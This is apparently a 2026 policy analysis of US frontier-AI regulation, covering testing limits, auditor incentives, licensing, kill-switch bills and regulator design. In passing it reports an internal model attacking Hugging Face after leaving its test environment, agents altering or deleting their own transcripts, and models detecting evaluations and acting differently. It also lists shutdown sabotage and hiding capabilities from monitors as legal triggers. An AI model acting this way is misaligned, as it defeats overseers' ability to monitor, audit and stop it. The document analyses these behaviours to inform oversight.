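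Tests tied to release also miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for independent examination of models before developers deploy them "both internally and externally".

### What the public testers can afford

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, and it probably has a few dozen staff. CAISI has agreements with five developers, any of which can withdraw. It signed the first two in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

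The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, more than five times CAISI's budget, and over 100 technical staff. It can therefore run more tests on each model and employ specialists in several kinds of risk.

At six models a quarter, CAISI would examine 24 a year. If it spent its whole budget on them, it would have $625,000 for each, which would have to cover salaries, computing and secure facilities. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, a figure that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has also proposed. That budget would raise the amount per model to about $4 million. More money alone won't end the shortage of qualified staff, but without enough funding CAISI would have almost nobody to carry out a testing law.

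### What a clean result proves

Even a well-funded tester can't always establish that a model is safe. Developers often base their case for safety on low scores in tests of dangerous tasks, because safeguards matter less if the model can't do those tasks. That argument fails once the model can do nearly everything in the test. Researchers then call the test saturated, because it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. When researchers published Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in 2024, the best model solved 17.5 per cent of them without help. Within two years, leading models solved nearly all of them. A perfect score does not prove that a model can bring down a power grid, but it gives no reason to think that it can't. Testers then have to build harder tasks or examine the safeguards themselves.

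Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

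Test results can be misleading if a model recognises the test and behaves differently in real use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a model might learn something similar by accident if its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for instance by replaying records of real work, but they cannot be sure that the model will not recognise the test.

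Tests can miss rare failures even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without doing anything harmful. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If people run the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30,000 failures daily.

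As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Clean trials | Failure rate probably below | Failures still possible each day in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the trials cannot prove it. At $1 a trial, the trials in the last row would cost $30 million, twice CAISI's annual budget, and a trial in which an agent works for hours costs much more than $1. The limit is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. Attackers search for the unusual requests that make a model fail, so the model may fail much more often for them than in the tests.

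Testing works much better on common failures. GPT-6 Astra attacked an outside software project in 29.2 per cent of AISI's runs. At that rate, ten runs have about a 97 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Testers can also concentrate on the situations most likely to cause trouble, as AISI did when it picked ten scenarios for closer study. A regulator can therefore rely on tests to find dangerous abilities and frequent misbehaviour. For rare failures, it needs an auditor to check whether the developer would notice one after release and stop it in time.

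### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

The FRONTIER Act relies more on private auditors than on government testers. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which the House referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has two layers of outside checks, along with reporting rules and emergency orders.

The bill would require every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The developer would send the third party's report to the Commerce Department and the US attorney general, and publish a redacted version. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private firm licensed by the government, to judge whether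 their framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Lori Trahan's office. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The second layer is meant to catch weak plans, which a compliance audit would pass. Under the bill, IVOs must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If they do, its safeguards are adequate. This is very difficult to judge because no existing test can settle whether the chance of disaster is, say, 1 per cent or 10 per cent a year. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. An auditor who puts the chance at 1 per cent would accept the model, because the expected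 loss is $10 billion a year, but one who puts it at 10 per cent would reject it, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with a technology that changes faster than the law. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked its sponsors to clarify some of the audit provisions. Industry critics had already attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sexton, by contrast, objects that neither version requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public.

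Changes to the bill in November 2026 would guarantee auditors' access, have the government assign auditors to developers, and add corrective orders. A corrective order requires a developer to fix a particular fault while its products stay available. This would give officials an option stronger than noting a problem in a report but milder than shutting down a model in an emergency.

Access is of little use to auditors if the evidence is gone. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless events are recorded as they happen. An annual audit might take place eleven months after an agent misbehaved, and OpenAI's agents found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. Lawmakers could require developers to keep logs on a separate system, where the agents cannot change them.

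The first compulsory audits will take place in Illinois, unless Congress acts sooner. They will be annual and start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The delay gives auditors time to develop methods and hire staff, but it leaves the models of 2026 and 2027 without a compulsory audit. A federal law could also override the Illinois requirement before the first audit takes place. AVERI wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready.

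### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become "rubber stamps" for this reason. The arrangement gives auditors a reason to be lenient so that they keep their clients, and it gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate those securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The banks' payments were not the only cause of the inflated ratings, since the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could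 fall nationwide. Audits of frontier AI could easily have both weaknesses if developers pay their auditors, who would be judging the risk of disasters that have never happened.

The pressure could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but an IVO with two would lose half its income if one left.

The FRONTIER Act has several defences against this. The U.S. House text forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to check thoroughly, but also a reason to list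 every conceivable fault so that it can later point to a warning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the IVOs remained independent. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as a lesson from finance.

None of these rules changes who chooses the auditor, so the November change on assignment is important. Congress considered the same remedy for credit ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. But the final law required only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

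Experimental evidence supports assigning auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this on factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

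The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's safeguards. CAISI could still repeat a random sample of the tests in each audit if it had the budget, which could come from a fee on all large developers. Officials who disliked a company could assign it a hostile auditor, but choosing auditors at random from the list of licensed firms would largely prevent that.

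## Licensing, approval before release and powers to stop a model

Officials can learn from a test or an audit that a model is dangerous and still have no power to keep it off the market. Licensing would let them block a model before release, and an emergency power would let them stop one afterwards. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither for frontier models, although in June the government used export controls to take two models off the market.

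### Four kinds of licence

People use the word "licensing" for rules about four different activities.

| Activity that needs permission | What the authority examines | Risks it can address | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating as a frontier developer | The company's security, staff and safety procedures | Careless practice, theft of weights, poor control of internal models | A well-run company can still train a dangerous model |
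| Starting a training run | The developer's plans and safeguards | Escape or misuse during training and internal use | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet |
| Releasing a model | Test results for the finished model | Misuse by the public, harmful behaviour in customers' hands | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Using a model for a purpose | Evidence about that purpose, such as reading scans | Errors in a particular setting | Criminal misuse, and agents that act outside their task |

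Approval before release would not have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack. A training licence could have required stronger containment, and a licence for OpenAI as a company could have required it to tell its leaders when agents broke the rules.

Requiring approval before release might even increase the risk from internal use. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Encode quotes, argues that many of the most worrying risks come from models companies use internally. Extra barriers to release would lengthen the time when only the developer has access to a model. One remedy is to require permission before a company deploys a new model internally, as well as before it sells access.

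*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an independent commission that would grant three kinds of licence covering several stages of AI development and use. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. They would have to submit plans for managing risk, including a way to shut the system down. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence for each declared purpose, with automatic approval for products much like existing ones.

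The third licence would apply to data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Their operators would have to track the hardware and verify customers' identities, so that nobody could train a large model unnoticed. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed. A data centre of that size would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many sites that could not train a frontier model on their own.

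ControlAI would also prohibit some capabilities in models of any size, including surpassing human intelligence at general tasks, escaping a designated environment and improving other AI systems. The ban on improving other AI systems would stop work that is already routine at developers such as Anthropic.

### How drug approval would work for a model

Most people who call for an "FDA for AI" mean a release licence. The table lists the stages by which the US Food and Drug Administration controls a new drug, with a possible equivalent for a frontier model.

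| Stage | New drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The company gets clearance for human trials, then files the results | The developer registers before training, then files test results and details of its safeguards |
| Evidence standard | Well-controlled trials show that the drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | No agreed standard exists; one option is proof that safeguards withstand expert attack |
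| Decision | Usually 8 to 12 months after filing | Weeks, if the model is to remain current |
| Conditions | Prescription only, warnings, further trials | Access for cyber defenders first, compulsory filters, limits on some uses |
| Monitoring | The manufacturer reports serious unexpected side effects within 15 days | Incident reports, protected logs, repeat tests |
| Withdrawal | The FDA can revoke approval after offering a hearing; the health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard | The developer switches off a hosted model, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded |

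Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?*. The government requires a minimum of experiments and makes permission depend on the results. The system works largely because the FDA controls the only legal way into the market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes that control as the agency's "big stick" in its study of FDA-style regulation. A drug company cannot market its product to doctors without approval, so it has a strong incentive to produce the evidence. Fines alone are weaker because the largest technology companies can budget for them. The FDA can also bar people from the industry for misconduct and have border officials detain suspect imports.

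Frontier AI has no single point of entry to the market, because a company can sell a model through an app, license it to other businesses, publish the weights or keep it for itself. AI Now points out that if developing AI internally brought a company into the regulated market, Walmart would count as an AI company. Federal rules control some entry points. Cloud services, for example, need certification before they hold government data, but a developer can do without government customers.

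Carpenter and Ezell identify further problems, including how to define the product. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep retraining a model and connecting it to new tools. If every change needed a fresh application, the regulator would receive more applications than it could handle. If no change did, a developer could get approval for a weak version and then strengthen it.

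They also emphasise deep uncertainty about the harms. Drug regulators can estimate how often a side effect occurs because trial patients broadly resemble the patients who later take the drug. Nobody can draw a similarly representative sample of what people will ask a model to do.

Responsibility is also more divided for AI than for drugs. One manufacturer is responsible for a drug, but a harmful AI agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a customer's instructions. The harm can also spread to people who never used the product. These differences strengthen the case for controlling release, but they also make it harder to decide what a test should measure.

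Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, but they do not rule out requiring approval later. They suggest that governments first learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests. Congress also built the drug system gradually. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Congress did not require explicit approval and proof that the drug worked until 1962. However, disasters prompted both laws, and a gradual approach to AI could also delay the strongest powers until after a disaster.

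An AI licensing agency would start with less legal protection than the FDA had for most of its history. AI Now notes that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore need to state explicitly that the agency may decide questions such as when an updated model counts as a new one. Otherwise developers could challenge each decision in court.

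### The case for a gate

Writing for Third Way in August 2026, Sexton argued that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. The comparison with cars is weak because American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government usually steps in afterwards with checks and recalls.

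Sexton's better argument is that officials already have an informal veto over releases, so the choice is between a secret veto and a lawful one. Under Sexton's plan, every decision to block or release a model would be time-limited, reversible and explained as openly as possible. Operators of critical infrastructure would get access before the general public, and monitoring would continue after release.

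Either CAISI or private verifiers could do the vetting. Sexton thinks CAISI could use classified information more easily, but warns that a president could misuse CAISI's power over releases. Private verifiers might be more independent of the White House, but hiring them would not remove politics from the decision, because the FRONTIER Act leaves the power to stop a model with the commerce secretary.

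Licensing also puts the burden of action on the developer, which has to persuade officials to approve its model. Under a testing law, officials have to spot the danger and then persuade the developer to respond. A developer loses money while it waits for approval, so it would have good reason to test carefully and hand over whatever officials ask for.

The same shift lets an understaffed or hostile agency block a model by doing nothing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) warns that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers often release a new model within months.

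In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose a deadline to prevent such delays. Every frontier model would need a licence based on an independent audit, but the audit would count as approved if officials did not act within a set time. The review would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They base the proposal on American merger law, under which companies notify the government and can usually complete a deal after 30 days unless officials ask for more information.

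A deadline protects developers from an idle regulator, but if CAISI had too few staff to finish a review in time, a dangerous model could go on sale with official approval. Congress could reduce this risk by letting officials extend the deadline once, with written reasons, when a test has revealed a specific danger.

### Objections to a gate

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government would find it increasingly hard to stop unlicensed developers, because the knowledge needed to build large models is widespread and the cost is falling. Those most likely to misuse a model are also the least likely to apply for a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the targets of attacks, for instance by improving software security, because those defences work no matter who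 built the model.

Supporters can reply that licensing need not block a dangerous capability forever to be useful. Few companies can afford the most expensive training runs, so a licensing requirement can delay the capability's first public release. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. But this argument justifies a delay of months, not a permanent refusal, and the benefit disappears if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

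Licensing also raises free speech concerns. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before expressing something. Londoño sees a particularly high risk of political retaliation when a product can create expressive content. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions, starting with reasonable safety demands and later asking for changes to a model's answers about politics. The Center for Data Innovation points to the rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review, which has caused years of disputes over delays and cuts.

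Whether a licence would survive a free-speech challenge depends largely on what it controls. In 2001, in a case about software for unlocking DVDs, a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech but that Congress could restrict what the code does. By that reasoning, a rule against releasing a model that can break into a power station's computers would be easier to defend in court than a rule about biased answers. AI Now suggests that requiring approval for sale instead of for marketing might also reduce the constitutional risk.

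In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to act quickly, go to court to prevent a showing and prove its case there. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. Supporters of licensing like it because it would instead make developers prove that their models are safe.

Critics also doubt that tests are good enough to decide whether a company may sell its product. Lyons points out that developers have not been able to eliminate even hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

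The strength of this objection depends on the evidence standard. If a developer had to prove that its model was safe, the regulator could hardly approve anything, because no practical number of trials can rule out rare failures. If officials instead needed positive evidence of danger to refuse a licence, they could rely on tests, which are good at detecting dangerous abilities and frequent misbehaviour. This second standard would let some dangerous models through, but it is the only one that current tests can support.

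### When a gate pays: a worked example

An invented example shows how test errors affect the value of requiring approval before release. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 models, of which 2 per cent are dangerous. Its test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. The regulator blocks every flagged model.

| | Flagged and blocked | Released | Total |
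|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 blocked models, about 14 per cent, are dangerous. The test is still informative, since a blocked model is seven times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. But safe models are so common that even a modest error rate produces far more false alarms than dangerous models caught.

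Suppose society loses $2 billion for each safe model the regulator blocks and $0.3 billion from the delay each review causes. The false alarms then cost $196 billion and the delays $300 billion, a total of $496 billion. The gate prevents 16 dangerous releases, so it pays only if each of them would have cost more than about $31 billion on average.

In general, the break-even cost is ((1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *D*) / (*p* × *s*). Here *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, *B* the cost of blocking a safe model and *D* the cost of delay per review. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

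| Assumption changed | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Break-even cost of a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | $31 billion |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 7% | $62 billion |
| 5% of models are dangerous | 30% | $12 billion |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 67% | $2.9 billion |
| The test catches 40% of dangerous models | 8% | $62 billion |
| The test catches 95% of dangerous models | 16% | $26 billion |
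| The test wrongly flags 2% of safe models | 45% | $21 billion |
| Blocking a safe model costs $10 billion | 14% | $80 billion |
| Delay costs $0.05 billion per review | 14% | $15 billion |
| Delay costs $1 billion per review | 14% | $75 billion |

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so $31 billion corresponds to roughly 2,400 deaths. An incident that barely met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, with $1 billion in property damage, would be far too small to justify this gate. A pandemic started with a model's help could easily be large enough. The $31 billion is also an average over all dangerous models. If only one in ten of them caused a disaster, each disaster would have to cost $310 billion to justify the gate.

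With these numbers, a faster review improves the result more than a more sensitive test does. If flagged models were tested again and the two tests made independent errors, 57 per cent of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But the break-even cost would fall only to about $28 billion, because every model would still have to wait for the first review.

The row with 20 per cent suggests a better design. A regulator could accept a short notification for most models and hold back for full review only those with a warning sign, such as a high score on a hacking benchmark. A much larger share of the reviewed models would then be dangerous, and the other models would face little delay. Dangerous models with no warning sign would escape review, so officials would still need a way to act after release.

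Two further considerations make a gate harder to justify. If another developer released an equally dangerous model anyway, blocking the first might prevent only half the harm, and the break-even cost would double to $62 billion. The example also assumes that without a gate there would be no review at all. If a law already required the same test, and developers voluntarily held back 12 of the 16 dangerous models it flagged but released all the safe ones it flagged, the power to block would stop only four more dangerous models, at a cost of $196 billion in false alarms, or $49 billion each.

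### Powers to stop a model

An emergency power doesn't require the regulator to review every model. Sexton notes that the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to a model still in development, so they could cover an internal research model that a release licence would miss.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains the most detailed stop power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would cover AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from such technology. Companies would have to be able to cut off a single user, stop the system from producing output, or shut it down.

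The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by the system killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
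- The developer or operator lost control, which includes any case where the system pursues a goal that they did not intend.

The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, whereas under Beier and MacCarthy's licence a lack of response would favour the developer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These protections are better than those Anthropic had in June, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order. It requires a report to Congress but not published reasons.

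Three of the four triggers set no minimum level of harm. An agent that reorganised the wrong files while pursuing an unintended goal could count as out of control. The order would have to be proportionate, so a court might reject a full shutdown over something so small, but the wording leaves officials wide discretion.

The bill is also too narrow because it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. This exclusion would seem to apply to the Hugging Face attack, as Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* suggests. The government could argue that the attack wasn't red-teaming, because the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition requires, but OpenAI could still call the exercise structured testing. A better rule would exempt simulated harm but cover any test in which a model reaches a real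 outside system.

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in about $164 million a day, so it could afford the fine for some time. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

None of this would work on open-weight models. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect them, because a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator can prevent the spread of these models only before their weights are published. This is the strongest argument for requiring approval before release rather than relying on an emergency power, provided that the requirement applies only to models with demonstrated dangerous capabilities.

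Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The developer would decide when to use the switch, which removes the danger of a political shutdown. But the developer would lose revenue by using it, and its leaders might recognise the danger too late, as OpenAI's did with the Hugging Face attack.

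On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but the Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A cost or revenue threshold like the one in the House bill would address much of that concern. Paul also proposed a committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy rejected another study and told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

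On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a further bill, the bipartisan SAFE AI Act (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Four days later, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticised recent California and congressional proposals for assuming that someone could recognise an imminent catastrophe, without defining the evidence that would justify a shutdown. It also asked whether anyone had tested the shutdown procedures. Regular drills would be a cheap way to test them, and could show whether a hospital or power company can switch to a backup when its model stops. The AI Kill Switch Act asks officials only to consider this.

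### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go beyond licensing and ban the most capable systems. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It was unclear how much support the bill would get. In mid-September, neither this bill nor the bills from Kennedy and Hawley had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

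*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a proposed law that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek international agreements to stop development elsewhere.

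The argument for a ban is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. An emergency stop is useless if a system can prevent people from using it, and a test before release comes too late if the system can escape during training. In the worked example, a large enough disaster would justify almost any measure to prevent it. That reasoning still requires estimates of how likely the disaster is, how far an American ban would reduce the risk if other countries continued, and what people would lose if the ban stopped useful systems that would never have caused a disaster.

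The definition is the bill's most serious practical weakness. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably meet that description already, as *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* argued in the magazine Reason (November 2026). The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This ability is closer to the danger the sponsors fear, but no laboratory could safely test for it in full.

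The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the new agency started work. CISA missed its deadline for a much simpler set of cyber incident rules, so a pause meant to last months could last years. Companies would have a strong reason to help the agency start quickly, but opponents of AI development would have just as much reason to obstruct it.

Reason reports that in November Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would prohibit an activity instead of a level of intelligence, so inspectors could look for that activity in a company's research records. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the work of building a new model an existing model may do, since engineers already use models to write the code that trains their successors.

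## Commission, government department or industry-funded body

In June 2026 the commerce secretary, who answered only to the president, had the power to take a frontier model off the market. Congress could give such powers to a commission, whose members decide by vote, or to a new office with a single head inside a government department. It could also let AI companies fund a private body that writes and enforces rules under a public agency's supervision, as American stockbrokers do. The table compares these forms as they usually work in the United States.

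| Question | Commission | Office in a department | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders? | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president with the Senate's consent, or the department's secretary | The member companies and the board |
| Who can remove them? | The president, at will if the commission enforces the law | The president or the secretary | Mainly the board |
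| Who pays? | Congress, which may recover the cost through fees on companies | Congress | The member companies |
| Who may see classified findings? | Commissioners and staff with security clearances | Staff with security clearances | Only people whom a government agency has cleared |
| How does it hire staff? | Under federal pay and hiring rules, unless Congress relaxes them | Under the same rules | At salaries it sets itself |
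| Where do appeals go? | A federal court | Often the secretary, then a federal court | An internal panel, the supervising agency, then a federal court |

### A commission for AI

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed a commission of five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more than a single head and considers more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its rules and fines, and probably its emergency orders. Sunstein left open whether it should have licensing powers and whether AI companies should pay for it.

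Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Each has five members, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Both commissions recover nearly all their costs from the companies they regulate, but Congress sets their budgets and the fees are compulsory. A nuclear company therefore can't punish the NRC for a decision by withholding money, which makes this arrangement safer than voluntary industry contributions.

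A commission also makes disagreement visible. In June, the commerce secretary had no colleague with the right to publish a dissent from the order against Fable 5. If a commission had considered the order, its members would have had to vote, and a dissenting member could have published Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could do the same thing.

But a commission can be slow in an emergency. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, investigators criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's confused response, and in 1980 President Carter and Congress gave its chair sole authority to act in an emergency. An AI commission would probably need a similar rule. The chair could suspend a model for a few days, after which the full commission would have to vote on whether to extend the suspension.

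The commission might also be unable to impose fines itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own proceedings, because defendants had a right to a jury trial. If courts extended that reasoning to AI, the commission would have to sue a developer in federal court to collect a fine, which could take years.

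### The ruling on removing commissioners

Until recently, the law also protected members of most commissions from being removed over policy disagreements. The president could remove them only for serious failings. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three.

The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Court upheld the same statute after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner.

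Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the constitutional text, which gives the executive power to one president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to use that power and can be responsible for their conduct only if free to dismiss them. In 1935 the Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected that description, and the majority held that the FTC performs executive functions when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues in federal court. The majority overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

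Sunstein's commission would do all of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will. Sunstein accepts that Congress probably lacks the power to make it independent, and suggests that a president might publicly promise to remove members only for cause, though no court could enforce such a promise. Trump had already fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, so even commissioners who work mainly on safety cannot assume that a president will keep them.

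The ruling still leaves room for some independence. The Court accepted that a body with no executive power may fall outside the president's control, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress do its work. Congress could therefore try to protect a board that investigates AI incidents and publishes its findings but cannot punish anyone. Such a board would have a better legal basis than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which existed only under an executive order. Its protection would be less certain if it could force companies to hand over evidence, because the Court treated the FTC's investigations into whether companies obey the law as executive work.

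The Court also left open whether its ruling applies to specialist courts such as the Tax Court, or to the Federal Reserve, which has a distinct history. In a second case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes that decision as upholding the governors' job protection. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes it more narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had not let the governor answer the accusations. On either reading, an AI regulator would have no comparable history to rely on.

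The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to restrain a president. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can set an agency's procedures, require a quorum, or require more than a bare majority for a decision. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule that four must agree would let the two minority members block a decision together.

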